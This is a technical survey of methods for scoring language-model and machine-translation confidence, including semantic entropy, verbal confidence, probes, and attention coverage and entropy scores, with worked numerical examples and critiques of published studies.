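Suppose the best translation has a probability of 0.10 in two cases. In the first, a few good rewordings have similar probabilities and the tenth candidate has 0.001, so the ratio of the best to the tenth (k = 10) is 100. In the second, the tenth candidate still has 0.08, and the ratio is 1.25. The model separates good candidates from bad ones only in the first case, but the sequence probability is the same in both. The other score, tail thinness, rescales the candidates' probabilities to sum to one and adds up their squares. It is high when a few candidates hold most of the probability.

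Flores and colleagues fine-tuned two small models and measured the rank correlation between each confidence score and translation quality. For BART Base on German and English, the correlation was 0.65 for tail thinness and 0.03 for the average token probability. For Flan-T5 Base on the same languages, tail thinness had the lower correlation, at 0.19 compared with 0.37 for the average token probability. The study reports absolute values, which don't show whether a score ranked the translations in the right order or in reverse. It also used 100 candidates for each input, which takes a lot of computation with a large model. Using more candidates would not have fixed some failures, because Flan-T5 sometimes mistranslated key terms with high confidence.

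### Comparing repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. This requires only the text of the answers. They have to be sampled randomly, since greedy decoding would return the same answer each time. Monte Carlo dropout, a related method for translation, produces variation by randomly switching off parts of the network.

The simplest measure is the share of new answers that match the original exactly, but this counts any rewording as disagreement. Lexical similarity is more lenient. For M answers s₁ to s_M, it averages the word overlap over all pairs:

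LexSim = (2 / (M(M − 1))) · Σᵢ<ⱼ ROUGE-L(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Word overlap is a rough guide to whether two sentences mean the same thing. "The deposit will be refunded" has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.91 with its negation, "The deposit will not be refunded", but 0.18 with the paraphrase "You will get your deposit back", because the words it shares with the paraphrase come in a different order.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, compares meanings instead. After sampling the answers, the method sorts them into groups with the help of an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" is not a statement by itself, but it is one as a reply to a question about France's capital. The method then adds up the probabilities within each group c and computes the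 entropy over groups:

p(c | x) = Σ_{s in c} p(s | x)

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) · ln p(c | x)

In the Paris example, the two wordings form one group with a probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.33.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also give a version that needs no token probabilities. It uses the share of answers in each group as that group's probability. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked in which year Mackenzie King first became prime minister. Seven answers mean 1921, two mean 1920 and one means 1926. The semantic entropy is

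−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 when they all agree to ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats when they all differ.

If all ten answers are 1920, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is −1 · ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also give 0, so the method assigns the highest possible confidence to a false answer. Similarly, the result of 0.80 would be the same if seven answers had been 1920 and two 1921. It applies to the question as a whole, so it does not favour any of the three years.

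The grouping can also separate answers that agree. If four of the seven correct answers read "1921" and three read "29 December 1921", a strict entailment model might put them in different groups, since a year does not imply a day. The groups would then contain 4, 3, 2 and 1 answers, and the entropy would rise to 1.28 even though the seven answers still agree on the year. Farquhar and colleagues saw this when a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in two others.

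Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another random draw could produce a different answer. For example, one model asked which protein a cancer drug targets sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. Semantic entropy misses errors that a model has learned from its training data, such as popular misconceptions, because they recur in every draw.

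Even so, semantic entropy did well in their tests. Across 30 combinations of six models and five datasets, with ten answers per question, its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. They argue that confabulations must therefore be a large share of all errors, which is a fair inference for the models they used, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. A more capable model might make fewer arbitrary errors, in which case consistent errors would be a larger share of its total.

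Counting the groups gives much of the benefit of semantic entropy. In Kuhn and colleagues' earlier test, on an OPT model with 30 billion parameters, the number of distinct meanings had an AUROC of 0.79 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, against 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, at 0.66 against 0.77. The sampling temperature, which controls how varied the draws are, also affected the results. Answers hardly vary at low temperatures and become less accurate at high ones. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, although Farquhar and colleagues later found their own version fairly insensitive to how they drew the samples.

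Generating the answers takes most of the compute. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but the method has to compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group. The entailment model that makes these comparisons is also usually much smaller than the model under test.

Long outputs are hard to compare whole, because two biographies of the same person may seem to disagree when they only cover different facts in a different order. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies by GPT-4 into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but the number of model calls grows with the number of claims.

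### Combining probability with consistency

Token probabilities describe one particular output, while repeated answers show whether the model would say something else on another try. CoCoA multiplies the two. Let y be the output to score, y⁽¹⁾ to y⁽ᴹ⁾ the further samples and s a similarity between 0 and 1, which Vashurin and colleagues obtain from a model trained to compare sentences. The uncertainty score is

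U(y | x) = u(y | x) · (1/M) · Σᵢ (1 − s(y, y⁽ⁱ⁾))

The first factor can be 1 − p(y | x), the negative logprob or the mean token entropy. The second is the average dissimilarity between the output and the samples. For example, an output with a sequence probability of 0.36 has a first factor of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. If seven of ten samples have a similarity of 0.9 to the output and three have a similarity of 0.2, the average dissimilarity is 0.31 and the score is 0.64 × 0.31 ≈ 0.20.

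Unlike semantic entropy, this score applies to a specific output, so an answer that most samples contradict scores worse than one they support. Vashurin and colleagues got worse results when they averaged the dissimilarity over all pairs of samples or added the two factors.

Tests of the method used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Averaging the results over the three models gives these prediction rejection ratios.

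| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Average dissimilarity alone | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| CoCoA Light with sequence probability | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

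CoCoA improves on sequence probability most in translation, where a good output can be worded in many ways, and least in question answering. Despite the arguments against it, sequence probability alone beat semantic entropy on all three tasks. The comparison used base models with seven or eight billion parameters, so this result may not hold for chat models.

Multiplication does not correct for repeated errors. If every sample agrees with the output, the second factor is zero, and so is the product. Ten identical wrong answers therefore get full confidence even when the token probabilities are low.

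CoCoA Light avoids sampling at the time of use. Vashurin and colleagues first measured the dissimilarity for a set of inputs by sampling, then trained a small network to predict it from the main model's hidden states. The training needed no correct answers, and quality fell only slightly, as the table shows.

### Asking the model

A user can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a version called P(True). The model first answers a question. It then sees the question and its own answer, together with a request to judge whether the answer is true or false, and the score is the probability it gives to the token for "true":

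P(True) = p("true" | x, ŷ, request)

Letting the model see several of its own sampled answers before judging one of them improved the results.

Training chatbots on human feedback tends to damage the calibration of their token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore asked models to state their confidence as a probability in plain text. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's stated probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. For GPT-4 the figures were 0.024 and 0.078. Asking ChatGPT for two guesses with a probability for each lowered its ECE to 0.050, perhaps because listing an alternative reduces overconfidence, as it does in people. The benefit was mainly in calibration, since stated probabilities and agreement were about equally good at ranking correct answers above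 wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the ECE of a single stated probability was still 0.389 for ChatGPT and 0.350 for GPT-4.

These models are long out of date, and stated confidence has become better at ranking answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 TriviaQA questions. The researchers worked without token probabilities, so in their version of P(True) the model is prompted for a number in a separate call.

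| Signal | DeepSeek AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | Sonnet AUROC | Sonnet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| P(True) in a separate call | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

Weaker models are much worse at this. In Alves and Vermeersch's automation test, the stated confidence of the small Gemma 2 2B was little better than chance. When Bouchard and Chauhan had Gemini 1.0 Pro mark its own solutions to simple arithmetic problems as correct, incorrect or unsure, its marks had an AUROC of 0.51.

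The advantage over repeated answers is less certain than it looks in the table. Three further answers allow only four possible scores, so many questions tie. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so the score of a single wrong answer can move the AUROC by more than 0.1. Still, agreement gave no warning of four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's, because all three further answers repeated the mistake. Semantic entropy would have missed these errors too, since it would have been zero.

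The confidence a model states also depends on how the user asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and varied the wording of the request, sometimes asking for the probability that the answer was wrong instead of right. The stated confidence moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4 and 9 percent of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A user who rewrites the prompt must therefore recheck the threshold. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) similarly found no self-evaluation method that worked best in every case. Its comparison included GPT-4.1 and the small Ministral-3-3B, and on each of three question-answering datasets a different method worked best for each of those two models.

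### Whether models act on the confidence they state

A stated probability is more useful if the model's own decisions follow from it. In January 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, introduced a test called RiskEval. It scores answers in the same way as Kalai and colleagues' rule, with the penalty λ for a wrong answer stated in the prompt and ranging from 0.1 to 100. In terms of λ, a model with a stated confidence of c should answer when

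c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 0.91. If a model outputs a confidence of 0.80 and still answers, that confidence implies an expected loss of 1.2 points.

The models almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed either. Telling them to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then made the decision for the models by applying the threshold rule to the models' stated confidence. These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, for penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled for the size of the penalty.

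| Model | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Score, model decides | Score, rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The rule improved the scores of all ten models. The paper takes this as evidence that the stated confidence was useful and that the models failed to use it. The second conclusion is better supported than the first, because much of the gain must have come from answering less often. All ten scores remained below zero, the score for declining every question, and ECEs of about 0.5 mean that stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

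The finding that models ignore the penalty may also be too general. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that four larger models declined more often as the penalty rose, though still not often enough. The two tests used different questions, prompts and models, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. In both tests, using a program to apply a simple check or rule outside the model worked better than letting the model decide whether to answer.

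### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to estimate, before answering, the probability that it knows the answer. The estimates partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigates what models learn from such training.

One study tested ten open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. It measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. The researchers added a small set of trainable weights to each model and a linear probe on its last hidden state, and trained both to predict this accuracy from the question and its options. On questions from topics absent from the training set, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy,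 compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the models stated in words before training. Some of this improvement may come from the switch from words to a probe.

The probe could have reached that figure without detecting errors at all. Yax and colleagues compared its predictions with output consistency, which for M options is

Con = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities over the options. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one of them has all the probability. For a model that is usually right, consistency is a good substitute for accuracy, but the two separate when the model is sure of a wrong option. If it gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, consistency is 0.88 and accuracy is 0.01.

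On medical questions, the probe's predictions for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The probe gave high scores to many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25 percent, the level expected from random guessing among four options, although the true accuracy was often close to zero. On arithmetic, the correlation was higher for accuracy (0.99) than for consistency (0.84).

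The likely reason is that the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from different specialities than those used in training. When Yax and colleagues tested every probe on every dataset, the predictions of probes trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic and consistency on everything else. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data. The probe seems to have learned which familiar kinds of question the model gets wrong, and to have relied on how concentrated the model's probabilities were for other questions.

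On topics it wasn't trained on, such a probe therefore gives roughly the same information as repeated sampling, but in a single pass, and it misses the same confident errors. The study tested small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so it doesn't show whether larger models can learn more than this.

### Other scores from hidden states

Most probes leave the model unchanged and need very little computation when used, but how well they work may depend on the questions used to train them. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the last hidden state to compare with semantic entropy. It had an average AUROC of 0.687, and it did worse when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another.

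Trajectory scores do without the training. For the Chain-of-Embedding score, Wang and colleagues average the hidden states of all output tokens at each layer, which gives a path h₀, h₁, …, h_L through the model. Let M be the distance between two points on this path and A the angle between them as seen from the origin. One version of the score is

CoE-R = (1/L) · Σₗ [ M(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) / M(h₀, h_L) − A(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) / A(h₀, h_L) ]

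where l runs from 0 to L − 1. A toy model with two layers and two-dimensional states shows what it measures. Suppose the path starts at (1, 0) and ends at (0, 1). If it goes straight through (0.5, 0.5), each step covers half the distance and half the angle, and the score is 0. If it goes through (2, 2) instead, the angles stay the same but each step is 1.58 times as long as the direct distance, and the score is 1.08.

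Wang and colleagues compare the longer paths of correct answers to deliberate thinking in people, but this analogy does not explain why a longer path should make an answer more likely to be true. Averaging over tokens also has the same risk as length-normalised probability, because one wrong name in a long answer may barely change the path. The calculation takes milliseconds once the model has produced its answer and needs no further samples.

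## Attention coverage and attention spread

Like trajectory scores, the simplest attention scores need only one output and no training. They are based on an intuition about translation. If the decoder barely attended to "Kaution" in the tenant's German sentence, the English may leave out the deposit. If it attended to "Kaution" at many steps, the English may mention the deposit twice. If it spread its attention over the whole sentence for every English word, the output may not correspond closely to any particular German word.

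Translation researchers call omitting source content under-translation and repeating it over-translation. *Implicit Distortion and Fertility Models for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder NMT Model* (2016) gives an example of each. One system produced "the organization of europe and the organization of cooperation in europe" because its attention stayed on the same source position for consecutive words. In another sentence, part of the source received no attention and its content was missing from the translation.

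### Adding up attention

Let aᵢⱼ be the attention weight that output token i gives to source token j. The attention coverage of source token j is the total over all I output tokens:

cⱼ = a₁ⱼ + a₂ⱼ + … + a_Iⱼ

A German word's coverage is 1.0 if exactly one English word translates it and the decoder attends only to the German word while writing that English word. Statistical translation systems kept a similar record of which source words they had already used. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu et al., 2016) brought the idea to neural systems by making coverage an input to the attention mechanism, so the model must be trained with it.

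Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, used coverage without changing the network. Their coverage penalty is

CP = β · Σⱼ ln(min(cⱼ, 1))

where β sets its weight. They added it to the length-adjusted logprob of each candidate translation in a beam search, usually with β = 0.2, so that a candidate that skipped part of the source would rank lower. It raised translation quality somewhat, but helped less after reinforcement learning, probably because the model had by then learned to attend to the whole source.

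In 2017, Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, adapted the penalty into a confidence score for finished translations. Their coverage deviation penalty also lowers the score for too much attention, and it divides by the number of source tokens J so that long sentences don't score worse merely for being long:

CDP = −(1/J) · Σⱼ ln(1 + (1 − cⱼ)²)

Three source tokens with coverages of 1.0, 0.2 and 2.5 show the difference.

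| Coverage | Term in the coverage penalty | Term in the coverage deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.49 |
| 2.5 | 0 | −1.18 |
| Score | −1.61 (sum, with β = 1) | −0.56 (mean) |

The older penalty misses the over-attended token completely, because min(2.5, 1) is 1. (The three coverages add up to 3.7, so they can't be a whole sentence. Each output token contributes exactly 1.0 to the total.)

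Coverage deviation penalizes neglect less than the older penalty does, however. As a token's coverage approaches zero, its term in the older penalty falls without limit, while its term in the coverage deviation falls only to −ln 2, or about −0.69. A coverage of 2.0 gives the same value. Coverage deviation therefore penalizes ignoring a word no more than attending to it twice as much as expected, even though a missing "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence and a repeated word is often only clumsy.

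### Spread in both directions

Coverage shows how much attention a source token received but not how it was distributed. A coverage of 1.0 can come from one output token that gave the source token all its attention, or from ten output tokens that gave it 0.1 each. Rikters and Fishel therefore added two scores based on attention entropy, which they call absentmindedness penalties. The first measures how widely each output token's attention spreads over the source:

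AP_out = (1/I) · Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ

An output token with weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 contributes −0.39, and one with three equal weights contributes −1.10. The second score, AP_in, divides the weights that each source token received by its coverage, so that they sum to one, and computes the same quantity over the output tokens. For the source token with a coverage of 1.0, this gives 0 if all the attention came from one output token and −2.30 if it came equally from ten. The overall confidence score is CDP + AP_out + AP_in.

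The formula above omits the minus sign that starts the version printed in the paper. That sign would make the values positive, but Rikters and Fishel report negative values and describe a score that is highest when entropy is lowest. These are their values for three translations into English.

| Output | CDP | AP_out | AP_in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence about the EU, where the source reported traffic accidents in Latvia | −0.900 | −2.809 | −2.137 | −5.846 |
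| "he was a good man with a broad heart" | −0.099 | −1.077 | −0.847 | −2.024 |
| A loose translation about a man who died in San Francisco | −0.250 | −1.740 | −1.46 | −3.45 |

The sign matters to anyone who implements the score from the paper, because the printed formula would give the unrelated sentence about the EU 4.05 and the good translation about the man with a broad heart only 1.83.

Entropy also depends on source length. Its maximum is ln 7 = 1.95 for seven source tokens and ln 40 = 3.69 for forty, so a threshold set on short sentences would reject many long ones. Dividing by the maximum removes this effect, but the 2017 scores aren't normalized this way.

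### Good translations with uneven coverage

Rikters and Fishel give the loose translation in the table as an example of their scores failing. Human judges rated it highly, but it scored well below the other good translation, and the two researchers concluded that their scores may penalise any departure from a word-for-word translation. However, the reference describes a chef found dead in the stairwell of a local mall, and the output mentions neither his job nor the place, so some of the low score may be deserved.

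The tenant's letter is a cleaner test. Suppose the decoder's attention is perfectly focused, so that each English word attends only to the German word it translates. The phrase "nach dem Auszug" literally means "after the move-out". In the translation "The deposit will be refunded after you move out", the three words "you move out" all attend to "Auszug", no word attends to the article "dem", and "will be" attends to the auxiliary "wird". We can compare this with a translation that stops after "refunded" and so leaves out when the tenant gets the money.

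| Coverage of | Die | Kaution | wird | nach | dem | Auszug | zurückgezahlt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full translation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Shortened translation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The coverage deviation is −0.43 for the full translation and −0.40 for the shortened one, so the worse translation gets the better score. Translating "Auszug" as three words lowers the full translation's score by 1.61 before averaging, more than the shortened one loses by ignoring both "nach" and "Auszug". The older coverage penalty correctly ranks the full translation higher. If each ignored word actually receives a coverage of 0.05, the penalty with β = 1 is about −3 for the full translation and −9 for the shortened one. But the full translation's loss comes from ignoring "dem", a function word that doesn't need translating into English here.

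Statistical translation addresses this problem with fertility, the number of output words that a source word produces. Tu and colleagues predicted each source word's fertility before decoding and used it to normalise the word's coverage. Rikters and Fishel suggest in a footnote that expected fertility could replace the fixed target of 1.0, but they didn't try it. With targets of 1, 1, 2, 1, 0, 3 and 1 for the German words, the full translation would score 0 and the shortened one −0.43. But fertility depends on the wording. A translator who wrote "on departure" would need only one word for "Auszug" and would lose points for not using three.

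### Outputs longer or shorter than the source

The coverages of all source tokens add up to the number of output tokens, so their average is I/J, which equals 1.0 only when the output and the source have the same number of tokens. The full translation has nine words for seven German ones, so its average is 1.29. If a tokenizer split the English into 14 tokens and left the German as seven, even perfectly uniform coverage would be 2.0 per source token, and the deviation would be −0.69. A decoder that ignored every source word would get the same score, so no fixed threshold could tell the two cases apart.

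Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, avoid this by dividing each coverage by the number of output tokens. The results πⱼ = cⱼ/I sum to one whatever the length. One of their anomaly scores, for which higher means more suspect, is the distance from a uniform distribution over the J source tokens:

W = ½ · Σⱼ |πⱼ − 1/J|

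This is the share of attention that would have to move to make the coverage even. It is 0.27 for the tenant's full translation and 0.43 for the shortened one, so it ranks them correctly. Still, perfectly even coverage is a poor target for a sentence with words like "dem". A second version compares the translation's attention distribution with those of good translations of similar length from the same model. It averages the distance to the closest few, so a translation needs to resemble only some of them.

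Dividing by length also discards information. An output that translates every source word twice would have the same πⱼ as one that translates every word once. This matters for language models, which often add unrequested text. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) notes that such additions may be only partly detached from the source, which makes them harder to detect than plain repetition.

*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes a simpler score, the proportion of source words that receive little attention (coverage below 0.2). The score is one in seven for the tenant's full translation and three in seven for the shortened one. It requires no assumption about how much attention a translated word should receive, but it can't detect over-translation.

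None of these scores depends on which words the model chose. If the decoder wrote "forfeited" instead of "refunded" while attending to "zurückgezahlt", the translation would tell the tenant that the deposit was lost, but every coverage and entropy score would stay the same. Rikters and Fishel acknowledge that their scores do not measure whether source and output words correspond.

### When focus is a warning

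Low attention entropy, which is taken as a sign of confidence, can also occur when a decoder focuses on the wrong part of the input. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) compared 2,882 correct German-to-English translations with 324 hallucinated ones, which had content detached from the source or erroneous repetition. Attention was more concentrated in the hallucinated translations (mean distance from uniform of 0.296, against 0.249 in the correct ones) and moved less between one output token and the next (0.082 against 0.124). It tended to stay on a few source positions instead of moving across the source as it did in the correct translations. These results contradict the paper's background section, which describes low concentration as the warning sign.

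Suppose, as an extreme case, that the tenant's German sentence ends in a full stop and all nine output words attend only to it. Each output word's attention is as focused as possible, so the 2017 score AP_out is 0, its best value. Coverage deviation, also from 2017, does detect the problem, with a value of −1.13, because the full stop has a coverage of 9 and the seven German words have 0. Entropy over the source is therefore safe to use only alongside a score that measures where the attention went.

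How well attention concentration detects hallucinations also depends on the type of hallucination and the decoder layer. For translations with no support in the source, Onyshchuk and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.946 using attention concentration in the third of the decoder's six layers, but 0.750 using the last. For repetitive hallucinations, the last layer's AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than chance. Guerreiro and colleagues had used only the last layer. Onyshchuk and colleagues tested only one translation model, so the best layer may differ in others.

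Studies disagree about whether a hallucinating model neglects the source. Earlier work found low source contributions in artificial hallucinations, created by inserting random words at the start of the output. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) examined hallucinations that a model produced itself after small changes to the source. Source contributions were slightly higher than in normal outputs, by about 0.1, and were disproportionately high at the beginning of the source. The study estimated these contributions without using attention weights as the measure, and the two measures may not agree. Still, the result suggests that the distribution of attention over the source is more informative than the total.

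### Coverage in decoder-only models

Without cross-attention, the source gets only part of each output token's attention, so its total coverage grows by less than 1.0 per token.

Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, found that little of a model's attention may go to the source. Their system uses Google's open model Gemma 4 E4B to translate speech while the speaker is still talking. They selected the eight attention heads, out of 336, that best matched output words to source words. Even in these heads, on average only 17 percent of the attention from the drafted words went to the source. Another 81 percent went to other parts of the prompt, including the translation so far, and 2 percent went to the draft itself.

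At that rate, the nine English words of the tenant's translation would give the German sentence a total attention of 9 × 0.17 = 1.53, or 0.22 per German word. If that attention were spread evenly, the coverage deviation would be −0.48 and the older penalty −10.6. A faultless translation would score as if the model had neglected every German word, so 1.0 is no longer a sensible target for each word's coverage.

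One remedy is to divide each output token's attention weights on the source by their sum, so that they add up to one again. However, this gives equal weight to an output token with 60 percent of its attention on the source and one with 1 percent, even though the model may have invented the second token.

Fuxa and Macháček mostly avoid the problem by using where the attention falls rather than how much there is. For each drafted word, their system smooths the attention and finds the source word with the most. If that word lies too far beyond the speech received so far, the system discards the draft from there on and waits. The system also has two optional thresholds on the amount of attention, but both were zero in the runs submitted to a 2026 competition.

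The choice of heads matters for this method. For English to German, attention peaked on the right source word 90.4 percent of the time with the eight selected heads and 68.5 percent with all 336, judged against word alignments by GPT-5 mini. Other studies also find that heads specialise. *Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies heads that map source tokens to target tokens, and *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes "source heads" that focus on the source text. A coverage score that averages over all heads dilutes the signal from these specialised heads. Yet translation quality in the speech system was almost the same with the eight heads as with all 336, despite the better alignment.

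### Coverage for parts of a prompt

García Gilabert, Escolano and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the translation capabilities of Large Language Models trained on parallel data*, redefined coverage for decoder-only models. They trained three models of two billion parameters on nothing but translated sentences. Each prompt has four parts, namely a beginning-of-sequence token, a tag for the source language, the source sentence and a tag for the target language. For a given head and a part P of the prompt, their coverage is

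cov(P) = Σᵢ (Σⱼ∈P aᵢⱼ)²

where i runs over the output tokens. (The indices in the paper are ambiguous, and this is the reading that fits its description.) Squaring gives extra weight to bursts of attention. If nine output tokens each give the source sentence 0.17, its coverage is 0.26. If one gives it 0.90 and the other eight give it 0.08 each, the total attention is nearly the same but the coverage is 0.86.

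This version of coverage describes what an attention head does and was not designed to grade translations, so a high value isn't good or bad in itself. García Gilabert and colleagues used it to decide which heads they could remove. For Spanish to Catalan, they removed 64 heads, 47 percent of the total, without loss of translation quality.

Their results also show that a part of the prompt can matter despite low coverage. The source-language tag had the lowest coverage of the four parts, at 0.56, and the beginning-of-sequence token had 18.5 times as much. But when they replaced the tag with a second beginning-of-sequence token, BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference translations, fell by about 9 percent on average, and by about 20 percent or more for translations from English. The model needs to read a language tag only once, perhaps in an early layer, so the tag would get a low coverage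 score even though the model uses it.

### Attention sinks

In four layers of the smallest of these models, output tokens attended almost exclusively to the beginning-of-sequence token. Such a token is called an attention sink. A head with no useful information to add can attend to it and barely change the hidden state.

Attention sinks make attention look focused. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that entropy is near zero when a model puts almost all its attention on one position, even if that position isn't the first. Suppose a head gives 0.90 to the first token and divides the remaining 0.10 equally among 20 others. Its entropy is 0.62, against a maximum of ln 21 = 3.04, so the head looks confident. If we leave out the sink and rescale the rest, the entropy rises to ln 20 = 3.00, the maximum for 20 tokens.

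This affects current methods. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EviRank*, estimate how reliable each position is when a language model ranks products for a shopper. One of their three signals is

1 − H / log₂ L

where H is the attention entropy, measured in bits, and L is the number of input tokens. The division makes prompts of different lengths comparable. The other two signals are the gap between neighbouring positions in the model's hidden states and the gap in its output probabilities. Yan and colleagues interpret low attention entropy as a focus on specific informative features. The head in the example above would get 0.79 out of 1 on this signal, almost all of it because of the sink. Combining three signals offers some protection, but excluding known sinks before computing the entropy would deal with the cause.

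*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found only a weak correlation between attention entropy and the entropy of next-token probabilities for tokens in a model's reasoning. A model can be sure of its next word while drawing on many parts of the context, or unsure while attending to a single part. Attention entropy could therefore add information to a score based on token probabilities, but the weak correlation could also mean that attention entropy is mostly noise.

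### Translations that drift from the source

Decoder-only models can also rely too heavily on their own earlier output. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama 2 7B. The Chinese source means "We just want you to honestly and sincerely say Sorry." The model wrote "Sorry, I'm just an AI and I cannot lie to you." Throughout most of the output, the already written "Sorry" contributed heavily to the next token, while the corresponding Chinese words contributed little. The contribution scores take more than attention weights into account, but the pattern is the one a coverage score is meant to detect.

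Zhang and colleagues tested whether more reliance on the source would help. One remedy increased attention to a small window of source tokens around the estimated position of the word being translated. Another, contrastive decoding, chose the token with the highest value of

ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − α · ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where α sets the strength of the correction. The second term is large for a token that would be likely even without the source x, so a stock phrase such as "I'm just an AI" loses ground. A third remedy fine-tuned the model with parts of the earlier output masked, so that it had to use the source.

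Human graders judged 64 of 100 translations, chosen for their low similarity to the source, to be hallucinations. Each of the three remedies reduced the hallucination rate by a factor of at least 2.5. Changing the attention changed the result, which is better evidence for a link between neglect and hallucination than a correlation would be. It doesn't show that neglect is common, because the researchers had collected the test sentences partly by looking for low source contributions, and on ordinary test sets the first two remedies made almost no difference.

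### Coverage of the requirements in a coding prompt

Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) use "coverage" in a different sense in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, a paper on software testing. They ask whether a set of tests checks every requirement in a prompt. In one of their examples, the prompt is for a function that averages the integers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, and returns −1 if n is greater than m. Suppose a model writes the function but leaves out the −1 case. Two ordinary tests would run every line of the program, so conventional coverage would be 100 percent even though neither test checks the missing behaviour.

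The method measures coverage by changing a language model's attention rather than adding it up. It first splits the prompt into separate requirements. The model then judges whether a test follows from the prompt, and the method records the surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability of the token for "yes". Next, the method increases the model's attention to one requirement and measures the surprisal again. If the surprisal falls by more than a set amount, the test covers that requirement. The prompt's coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

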